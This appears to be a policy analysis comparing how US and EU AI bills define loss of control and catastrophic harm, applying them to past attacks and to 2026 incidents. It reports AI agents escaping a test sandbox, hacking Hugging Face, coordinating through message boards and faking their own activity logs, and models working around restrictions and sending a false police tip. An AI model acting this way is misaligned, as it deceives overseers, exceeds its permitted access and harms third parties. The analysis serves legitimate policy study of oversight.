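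Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work, or if it could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and then carry out the plan. The ability alone is enough, so the ban would also apply to a perfectly obedient system. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a lower bar, requiring only that a system match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some current models arguably do that already.

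The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of California's threshold and the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. People who violated the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

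The most disputed part of the bill is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and for a system to modify its own functions.

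Reason objects that these traits describe AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, where they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that account the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Deception is even more common, because any model that can write a convincing phishing email can deceive people in some sense. A defender of the bill could answer that only deception that might lead to superintelligence should count, but a prosecutor might read the bill more broadly.

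Sanders and Casar could accept much of this criticism, since they want the companies to stop. Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. But the ban on traits fits badly with the rest of the bill. A company could hardly get a charter for a model that was illegal to possess, and if every frontier model has at least one of the traits, the new department would have nothing to charter until developers had removed them. The sponsors planned for the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but the ability to hack would be harder to remove, because a model that is good at fixing security flaws is usually good at finding them.

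The word "possess" causes another problem. If a student downloads a free model to write a thesis on software security, and the model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, the student now possesses a banned system. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so keeping the model after reading about its abilities could be a crime.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who considered an "existential catastrophe" the most likely result of the current path. The article also reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured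 approach".

| | EU code | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | People's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Seven kinds of misbehavior, plus scheming | Superintelligence and six precursor traits |
| Numerical harm threshold | None | None | None |
| Who judges the model | The developer, under EU supervision | The Energy Department | A new department and the courts |
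| Result of a bad finding | More safeguards until the risk is acceptable | A report | The model is illegal |

### Telling loss of control from a bug

The simplest objection to naming loss of control in a law is that software often fails to follow instructions, so a definition wide enough to cover a model with its own aims may also cover a shop chatbot that gives an unauthorized discount. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has this problem, but its computing-power threshold keeps most ordinary software out of the program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the threshold is deliberately high so that it captures frontier models and leaves out routine commercial AI. A shop's chatbot might still run on a frontier model, but the discount would then only add an entry to a government test report.

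The same breadth is much more serious in the Sanders–Casar bill, where a trait can make a model illegal. The European code largely avoids the problem because developers assess whether a risk is systemic, and discounting sofas would not be, however often it happened. That leaves a lot to the developer's judgment.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, discuss SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the European code as recent attempts to address loss of control. They argue that existing definitions differ too much in scope to be a good guide to action, and propose grading cases by severity and persistence. The mildest grade is a "deviation", such as the chatbot's discount. In a "bounded" loss of control, the damage is serious but people can still contain it. A "strict" loss of control is permanent.

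Lawmakers who want a clear line could define loss of control by how long it lasts, without requiring severe harm. For example, a law could cover any case in which a developer tried to stop a model and failed for more than 24 hours. The shop chatbot's discount would not count, because the shop can turn the chatbot off in a minute. A model still running on somebody else's servers after two days would count, even if it had done no damage. This test would be about as easy to verify as a casualty count, since server logs record when a model was running. But it would miss an escape that an alert employee stopped within an hour, and a developer would know about the delay only if it had noticed the escape.

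### What a test can establish

Measurement is a harder problem. The nonprofit MIRI had already warned in 2024 that nobody could reliably test for autonomy, and the arithmetic is also discouraging. Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of trying to escape in any one session. The chance of seeing no attempt in *n* test sessions is:

(1 − p)^n

If a model attempts to escape in 0.3 percent of sessions, the chance that 1,000 tests all come out clean is about 5 percent. A thousand clean tests therefore let a developer rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 0.3 percent. If customers start 10 million sessions a day, a rate of 0.3 percent means 30,000 escape attempts a day. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, which a deceptive model would not do.

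Misuse tests mostly measure ability. What matters most for loss of control is the model's inclination, which may show itself only rarely.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill can tolerate imprecise measurements because it is meant to produce information. If the Energy Department reported that a model's rate of escape attempts was between zero and 0.3 percent, Congress would have learned something, and no company would have lost a product. The European code requires developers to make a decision despite the uncertainty, so two honest developers with the same test results might decide differently. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids measuring what a model is inclined to do by banning abilities. Abilities are easier to demonstrate, because one successful break-in shows that a model can hack. But the same abilities make models useful, and nearly all the best models have some of them.

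Laws that punish people also raise a problem of proof, because it is much harder to show that a system pursued goals "different from those intended" than to count deaths. Suppose an engineer tells a model to get a program to pass all its tests, and the model deletes the tests. It followed the instruction but defeated the engineer's purpose. To decide whether this was loss of control, a court would need evidence of what the engineer and the developer intended, and most of that evidence would come from the company on trial. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill attaches no penalty to loss of control itself, so courts would not have to decide the question. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a criminal case might depend on whether a model had "greatly" accelerated AI research, though as Reason points out, the alternative word, "automate", has no such qualifier.

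### Warnings before the harm

The argument for naming loss of control is that a law limited to large harms gives the government no warning. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". If companies must report an escape only when it injures someone, the government will not hear about most warning shots. A model that copies itself to a rented server, runs there for three weeks and does nothing else has hurt nobody. The event still shows that the developer's safeguards failed, which is worth knowing before the next model is more capable.

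The three texts would apply very differently to this escape. The European code would probably require a report within five days of the developer learning about it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the widest definition, and the escape would clearly be an adverse AI incident, but developers only have to supply information on request, so the Energy Department would have to ask the right question. A definition of loss of control therefore gives little warning without a reporting duty. The Sanders–Casar bill would probably have made the model illegal before it escaped. That would be better than a warning if companies obeyed, but a company that had broken the law by building the model would have a strong reason to hide the escape.

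Laws like SB 53 already require developers to forecast disasters, so an advocate of harm thresholds could argue that developers should notice a dangerous tendency before anyone is hurt. This works for germ weapons, where a developer can trace the steps from a model's answer to an epidemic, but less well for an escaped model. Nobody knows what an escaped model would do next, and a company that cannot describe a route to 50 casualties can honestly leave the risk out.

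### Gradual loss and AI-run research

Some losses of control might happen without any incident. Suppose a company lets a model schedule its experiments, then review its code, then write the software that monitors the model. The engineers overrule it less each month because it is usually right, and after two years nobody left at the company could run the work without it. The model has obeyed every instruction without deceiving anyone or escaping, but the company can no longer shut it down without stopping its own research.

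SB 53's definition would miss this, since it requires a single incident and a model that evades someone. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would probably miss it too, because all seven of its items describe a system that departs from its instructions, its rules or its makers' intentions, or becomes unpredictable. The European definition fits much better, because people have lost the ability to reliably shut down the model. A developer would still have to recognize the problem in its own habits, and it might not while everything was going well. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on automating AI research would cover the company's conduct from an early stage, when the arrangement was still easy to reverse.

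AI that does AI research is also the clearest case of a danger that no casualty figure can measure, because faster research does not injure anyone or damage property. The worry is that systems could improve faster than people can test them, until the people nominally in charge are approving work they do not understand. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This is evidence that AI already speeds up its own development, but not that anyone has lost control of the process.

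The code lists AI that improves AI as a source of loss of control, so signatories have to consider it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to cover "automated AI development capabilities" in its plan for Congress. Neither text sets a limit on such AI. The Sanders–Casar bill does, but its limit is so strict that it would cover tools developers already use to write and test code.

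On November 11, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. That bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once, Reason found, and never defines it. A skinny bill would need a definition that distinguishes a model fixing a programmer's code from one that plans, runs and evaluates the experiments that produce its successor. One possible test is whether a person who understands the work approves each new training run before it starts. Officials could check that from a company's records, but the approval would mean little if reviewers relied on the model to explain what they were approving.

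## The definitions applied to real events

Most of the examples so far were hypothetical, and it is easy to make a hypothetical example fit a definition. This section therefore tests the harm thresholds on five real attacks between 1995 and 2025. AI models played no known part in any of them, so the section assumes that the attackers in each case used a frontier model and that its help was a material contribution. The remaining questions are whether the harm was large enough and whether the model's assumed part in it matches one of the pathways.

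### Sarin and anthrax

Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains on March 20, 1995. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020. About 5,500 people went to hospitals. In the commonly cited breakdown, hospitals classed 17 of them as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, mostly with eye problems.

On these figures, the attack barely exceeds SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The critical and severe cases add up to 54, and the total is between 54 and 68 because some of those patients may be among the dead. Deaths alone were far below 50. An analysis by the California State Assembly summarizes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out serious injuries and would exclude the attack. New York's first definition had a threshold of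 100, so it would have covered the attack only if a court had counted at least 32 of the moderately ill patients as seriously injured.

SB 53 does not define "serious injury". The battery provisions of California's Penal Code count loss of consciousness and protracted loss of organ function among serious injuries. A judge who used that list might include patients whose eyesight took months to recover and leave out the rest. SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties" either, but more than a thousand people with at least moderate symptoms would surely have qualified.

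The narrow margin matters less for planning than it seems, because a developer has to forecast a risk before there are any victims. The cult's sarin was impure, and a purer agent could have killed far more people. Anyone assessing beforehand what expert help might do for such a group would probably have predicted well over 50 victims.

The actual toll does matter for reporting, because one of SB 53's reportable incidents is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the legal research group LawAI, interpret this as requiring more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If the hospitals had classed 20 of the severe patients as moderate, a developer whose model had helped to poison thousands of people might have had no duty to tell the state. The state could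 not have added the victims of the cult's earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto, where eight people died, because that was a separate incident.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the reverse case, with few casualties and high costs. According to the FBI, they killed five people and made 17 others ill. That is at most 22 deaths and serious injuries, so the attack could qualify under SB 53 only through the damage. Schmitt and Zacchia estimated in 2012 that decontaminating the post offices and other buildings cost about $320 million, while one FBI document gives the total damage as more than $1 billion. A contaminated building is damaged property in the ordinary sense, but the higher figure presumably includes costs that have little to do with property.

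It would also matter whether two mailings three weeks apart were a single incident. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered both as a "scheme, or course of conduct", words that the legislature later removed. SB 1047 would probably have missed the letters, because its weapons item counts only mass casualties, so a lawyer would have had to rely on the catch-all clause. (The FBI concluded that the sender was an Army anthrax researcher. He would hardly have needed a chatbot's help, so the example is useful for testing thresholds but says little about what AI would add.)

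### Three cyberattacks

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world within hours, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in 2020, it put the combined losses of three American victims at nearly $1 billion.

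The total is ten times SB 53's threshold, but not all of it is "damage to, or loss of, property". Erased data should count, because the law's definition of property includes intangible property. Sales a company lost while its computers were down are a harder case, since the company never owned the money. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for the attack under its property insurance, but its policies expressly covered the destruction of data, and SB 53 has no such clause. SB 1047 counted "damage" without limiting it to property, which left more room for business losses.

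SB 1047 is hard to apply for a different reason. The attack had to hit critical infrastructure that mattered to California, and NotPetya closed a container terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. The attack easily qualified if that closure was enough for the worldwide damage to count, but it probably did not if only damage from the attack on the terminal counted.

Under SB 53, California's current law, the bigger obstacle to covering NotPetya is how the harm was caused. The law covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human supervision, and Russian officers planned NotPetya. It spread beyond their control after its release, but it was an ordinary program, not a model. If the officers had used a frontier model to write it, the model would have been writing code under supervision, so SB 53 still wouldn't cover one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record. The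 FRONTIER Act would probably cover that use as help with a cyber weapon, provided that the help was not publicly available.

Change Healthcare processes medical claims for much of the United States. Whether the February 2024 attack on it meets SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage depends mainly on which costs count. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion, of which roughly $2.2 billion was the direct cost of responding and the rest was lost business. The company also paid the criminals a $22 million ransom, which is plainly a loss of property but only about 2 percent of the threshold. Rebuilding damaged computer systems probably counts too, and if it made up half of the response cost, the attack would exceed the threshold. Lost business probably does not count.

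Nobody knows how many people the attack hurt. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74 percent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in approving treatment. Some patients may have suffered badly, but it would be hard to prove in court that a particular person died because a claims processor was offline.

A cyberattack at the end of August 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated that it cost the economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) across more than 5,000 organizations, mostly in lost output at the company and its suppliers. The company itself reported £196 million (about $260 million) of exceptional costs for the quarter. The cost to the economy is two and a half times SB 53's threshold, while the company's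 exceptional costs are about a quarter of it. The larger figure would meet the threshold only if lost output counted as lost property, which on an ordinary reading it does not.

The table assumes that the model contributed materially and that the attackers gave it directions, as they did with their other tools.

| Attack | Toll | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | 14 dead, 54 critical or severe cases | Covered | Covered, narrowly, because serious injuries count | Covered, if the help was not publicly available |
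| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 ill; $320 million to more than $1 billion | Doubtful | Only on the highest estimate, and if both mailings are one incident | Same as SB 53, if the help was not publicly available |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Uncertain: depends on the link to California | Not covered: humans directed it | Probably covered |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | Covered, if the model gave "precise instructions" | Not covered: humans directed it | Covered, if the response costs are property damage |
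| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Probably not covered: no critical infrastructure in California | Not covered: humans directed it | Probably not covered: mostly lost production |

If the attackers had only named a target and left the rest to the model, all three cyberattacks would fit SB 53's pathway. NotPetya would then probably qualify as a catastrophe, Change Healthcare might qualify depending on the response costs, and Jaguar Land Rover would still not qualify because of the kind of loss it suffered. SB 1047 might have covered the Jaguar Land Rover attack in that case, because its provision on crimes by poorly supervised models did not require the target to be critical infrastructure.

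Setting the threshold at $500 million or $1 billion hardly changes these results. It could matter for the anthrax letters, if their true cost was between the two figures and SB 1047's catch-all clause applied. Whether lost business counts as damage matters much more, because it decides the Jaguar Land Rover case at either threshold.

### Where the numbers came from

No drafter seems to have explained publicly why a catastrophe should start at 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Assembly committee that halved SB 53's casualty figure gave no reason, and New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act then adopted California's numbers. Arnold and Llerena call the threshold an "exceptionally high bar" for a basic, low-cost reporting duty.

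The harm thresholds are also hard to revise. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but has no similar provision for the harm threshold.

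SB 53's $1 billion threshold is fixed, whereas SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold every year. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, so SB 53 will gradually cover smaller disasters without being amended.

### The Hugging Face break-in

None of the AI incidents of 2026 is known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion. The legal question for these events is whether the developer had to report them.

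In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and had confined the models to an environment without internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that Hugging Face stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

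In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, Fortune reported. The research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

The officials who would have received a report under SB 53 decided that OpenAI did not have to file one. Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes an August 10 hearing at which Assembly members questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm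 that did not occur here, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

That clause applies only if a model deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but could not tell from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs make the case much stronger, since logs are one of the main ways developers monitor their models. Snow gave his opinion before the investigators' findings appeared in late August.

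The clause also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubted that, and their reading is better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. If the exclusion covered every test, the legislature would not have needed the words after "evaluation".

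The last condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a disaster with more than 50 casualties. The counterargument is that the models did two of the three things that SB 53 lists as pathways to catastrophe: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, and they evaded their developer's control. The damage stayed small partly because their target was the answers to a test and not, for example, a hospital's money. OpenAI could reply that this narrow aim is why the risk was small.

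A court could reasonably accept either argument. Until a court rules, the emergency office's view will probably prevail in practice. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every security incident. That is true, but it does not explain why an incident in which agents faked their logs should be exempt.

### SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act

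Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about the reporting duty. The bill's list of reportable incidents included a model doing things no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, and it had no exclusion for tests.

It is unclear whether the break-in would have met the requirement that an incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A lawyer for OpenAI could have argued that it only revealed a risk that already existed. But control failures usually matter because of what they reveal, so the clause would have covered few incidents if a court had accepted that argument. New York's first bill avoided the problem by requiring demonstrable evidence of a higher risk.

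SB 1047's main prohibition would have been less useful. It applied to releasing a risky model or using it for anything besides training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance, and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The state could have argued that a hacking test with the safeguards off was not reasonable if the models could escape. But OpenAI had tried to confine them, and a test with the safeguards on would have underestimated how dangerous they were.

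The deadline might have mattered more than the definition. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but it disclosed the break-in only on July 21. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred. If the signs in May were serious enough, the attorney general might have heard about the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not settle what OpenAI should have done in May, because they had agreed to cover only June 26 to July 13 and not to assess the company's safeguards.

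Under the FRONTIER Act, the break-in would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. (The bill's text is time-stamped the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters may well have chosen the wording before they knew about the case.) But neither the bill nor the summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) defines "loss of control", so OpenAI could argue that it kept control because it could always switch its models off. Arnold and Llerena also warn that it is hard to prove an incident meets terms like this one, and that they arguably do not fit this incident.

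The bill has another possible gap, because it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so OpenAI might claim that it was not yet in commerce. That argument is weak, because American courts interpret commerce broadly and the bill elsewhere requires reports on risks from internal use.

### The other incidents of 2026

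The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organizations are harder to classify because they started with a human mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. As a result, the models, which had been instructed to hack, hacked some real systems.

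Anthropic described the models' behavior as misaligned but narrow. It said they never deviated from the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and did not try to conceal evidence. On that account, SB 53 clearly required no report, because there was no injury or deception. But Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after Anthropic had changed a transcript to give the model stronger signs that the situation was real, though the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. SB 1047 might have covered the break-ins as a failure of administrative controls, if a regulator had accepted that they raised the risk of something worse. Whether they were a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act depends on whether that term covers a model that follows its instructions in the wrong place.

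Other incidents were milder. In October Anthropic (2026) published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

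The false tip was not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Even if it had been, the law requires reports only about frontier models and merely encourages them for smaller ones, and the amount of computing power used to train Haiku 4.5 is not public. The FRONTIER Act also covers only frontier models, but it might require a report whenever one of Anthropic's larger models works around a restriction, if that alone counts as a loss of control. The office receiving these reports could then get a great many.

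OpenAI (2026) reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. SB 53 would have required a report only if the deception clause applied.

The incident that best supports a wider reporting duty is one that OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked the company to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, and that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. In the other cases, the public learned something because a developer or the victim chose to publish it.

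| Incident | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Probably reportable | Probably not, though the deception clause is arguable | Probably reportable |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably reportable, if a frontier model was involved |
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | Uncertain | Not reportable | Uncertain |
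| OpenAI's research model gains limited internet access | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably reportable |
| Claude works around restrictions on public websites | Probably not | Not reportable | Uncertain; not reportable for smaller models |

Politico similarly concluded that none of the break-ins OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed during the summer triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

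### What a report would have contained

Even a mandatory report might not have revealed much. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer would not have to explain how it detected the problem, how long the models were loose, or whether it had seen earlier signs. Arnold and Llerena consider these among the most important questions about the Hugging Face case, and they want officials to have the power to investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the break-in, but it was a response to a disclosure and can't replace one.

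SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack to the state itself. This is useful because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does. But Hugging Face did not know at first whose models had attacked it, and the attack would still have had to meet the same definition.

The state could also learn about such events from the summaries that large developers regularly send it about the risks of internal use. A thorough summary from OpenAI might have mentioned agents getting out of a test environment. But the law doesn't define "internal use", so a company could treat a test as something separate.

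Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the deception clause makes a developer prove too much before it reports anything. Somebody had to investigate to know whether the agents at OpenAI had deceived anyone, or whether their behavior made a catastrophe more likely, but a report is supposed to start that investigation. They suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, demonstrate advanced abilities in fields like biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security. All of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in the table would arguably meet at least one of these criteria. This would create more paperwork about minor events, which they would limit by letting companies combine some reports and submit them periodically.

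A wider reporting duty would still depend on companies looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing old test runs, and every deadline in these laws starts only when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. A company that never reviewed its records would have had nothing to report, so a strict reporting rule without a duty to monitor could discourage companies from checking.

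Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office must publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports on or after January 1, 2027. If the office applies the same reading to every case, the summary will leave out the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

### The European Commission's inquiry

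European officials have taken more interest in the same events. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that its AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies shared voluntarily insufficient. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

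The Commission can, without first counting casualties, fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for failing to assess and reduce systemic risk. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment and that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had hit any organizations based in the EU.

The main legal obstacle is the act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Legal experts dispute whether it applies at all, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had apparently already released. The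 timing may also cause a dispute, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, after the companies had disclosed both sets of break-ins.

The Commission could argue that the exemption covers experiments inside a laboratory but not an attack on someone else's servers. The companies could answer that the attack was an accident during an exempt activity, and that the law does not exclude experiments that go wrong from the exemption. If the companies are right, a developer would have to plan for a model escaping after release, but might have no such duty under the act while testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

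## Whether misuse definitions made the risk sound less like science fiction

In 2024 Scott Wiener told a member of Congress that his bill was about pathogens and power grids, not the Terminator. If that kind of wording persuades people, critics of the later bills should have stopped calling the harms imaginary, and some did. But between 2024 and 2026 the legal duties also became lighter, OpenAI changed sides and AI models became much better at hacking, so the change in what critics say is weak evidence that the wording persuaded them.

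### What opponents said in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 NetChoice, a trade association, signed a letter that called SB 1047's harms "entirely theoretical". The California Chamber of Commerce's news site, CalChamber (2024), quoted another statement against the bill, whose signers expected the bill to do broad damage in return for "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits".

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act were still making this complaint a year later. In May 2025 NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and seven other signatories sent legislative leaders a letter titled *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*. They objected to holding developers liable for "unpredictable or theoretical harms" and contrasted the bill's "speculative benefits" with costs that were "all too real". American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Protect New York’s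 Tech Economy*, warned against "premature regulation based on hypothetical harms". Yet the version of the bill passed in June covered harm caused through weapons or crimes, not through AI evading human control.

The nine signatories also pointed out that the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed research computing project. They asked why any models should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous. This is a fair argument against the exemption, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

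NetChoice's own veto request was more careful. Hedger (2025), in *New York Senate Bill S6953B Veto Request*, granted that AI "can be used for good or for ill" and argued that the law should punish the people who misuse it. He compared AI developers to a software company whose word processor is used to write a fraudulent letter. The comparison is weak for a nerve agent, since a word processor doesn't give criminals chemistry knowledge they lack, but Hedger accepted that misuse happens and disputed who should be responsible for it. He also complained of vague standards, a patchwork of state laws, and a breach of the First Amendment, because companies would have to publish opinions about the harms their products might do.

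By September 2025, CCIA was writing about California's SB 53 in quite different terms. In a joint letter with CalChamber and TechNet, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it asked legislators to also cover smaller companies, to "fully address concerns about powerful models capable of catastrophic risk". The letter's other complaints were mostly about costs and secrecy, such as a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". In August, a different trade group, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), had opposed SB 53 together with four other bills as "heavy-handed".

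In four months, CCIA went from signing a letter about "theoretical harms" to signing one about catastrophic risk. The definitions can't explain this, because SB 53 was the bill that listed evasion of human control as a pathway to catastrophe. If weapons and crimes made AI risk sound believable and runaway machines made it sound ridiculous, CCIA should have taken the New York bill more seriously. The difference in duties is a better explanation, since New York's bill would have banned the release of some models and SB 53 did not. The California governor's expert group had also published its final report in June, and the trade groups repeatedly quoted it in their own favor, which would have made it awkward to dismiss the risks it described.

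Illinois legislators heard even less about speculation. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, given for NetChoice the day before the House vote, Bos (2026) objected mainly to the yearly outside audit, because there were no certified auditors or accepted auditing standards. She also criticized the phrase "no meaningful human oversight" in the definition of catastrophic risk, asking whether a person would have to review every decision or "every tenth decision". The wording is a real problem, and a lawyer who took the danger very seriously could object to it too.

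A week later, Bos (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*. The letter left out the complaint about definitions and suggested, as a fallback, striking the audit clause and signing the rest. That would have left the whole definition in force, including the part about models evading control.

CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) called the audits "premature" and recommended a study like the one Virginia had ordered. One subject of that study is "the nature and magnitude of AI-related risks", so CCIA had not conceded that the risks were large, though it had stopped arguing that they were small. The Consumer Technology Association asked Illinois to wait until California and New York had results to evaluate.

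Opponents also said more about federal authority. NetChoice called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" of AI tools, and Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that Congress had to act promptly. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers. Neither the federal argument nor the one about costs depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction could also want Congress to handle it.

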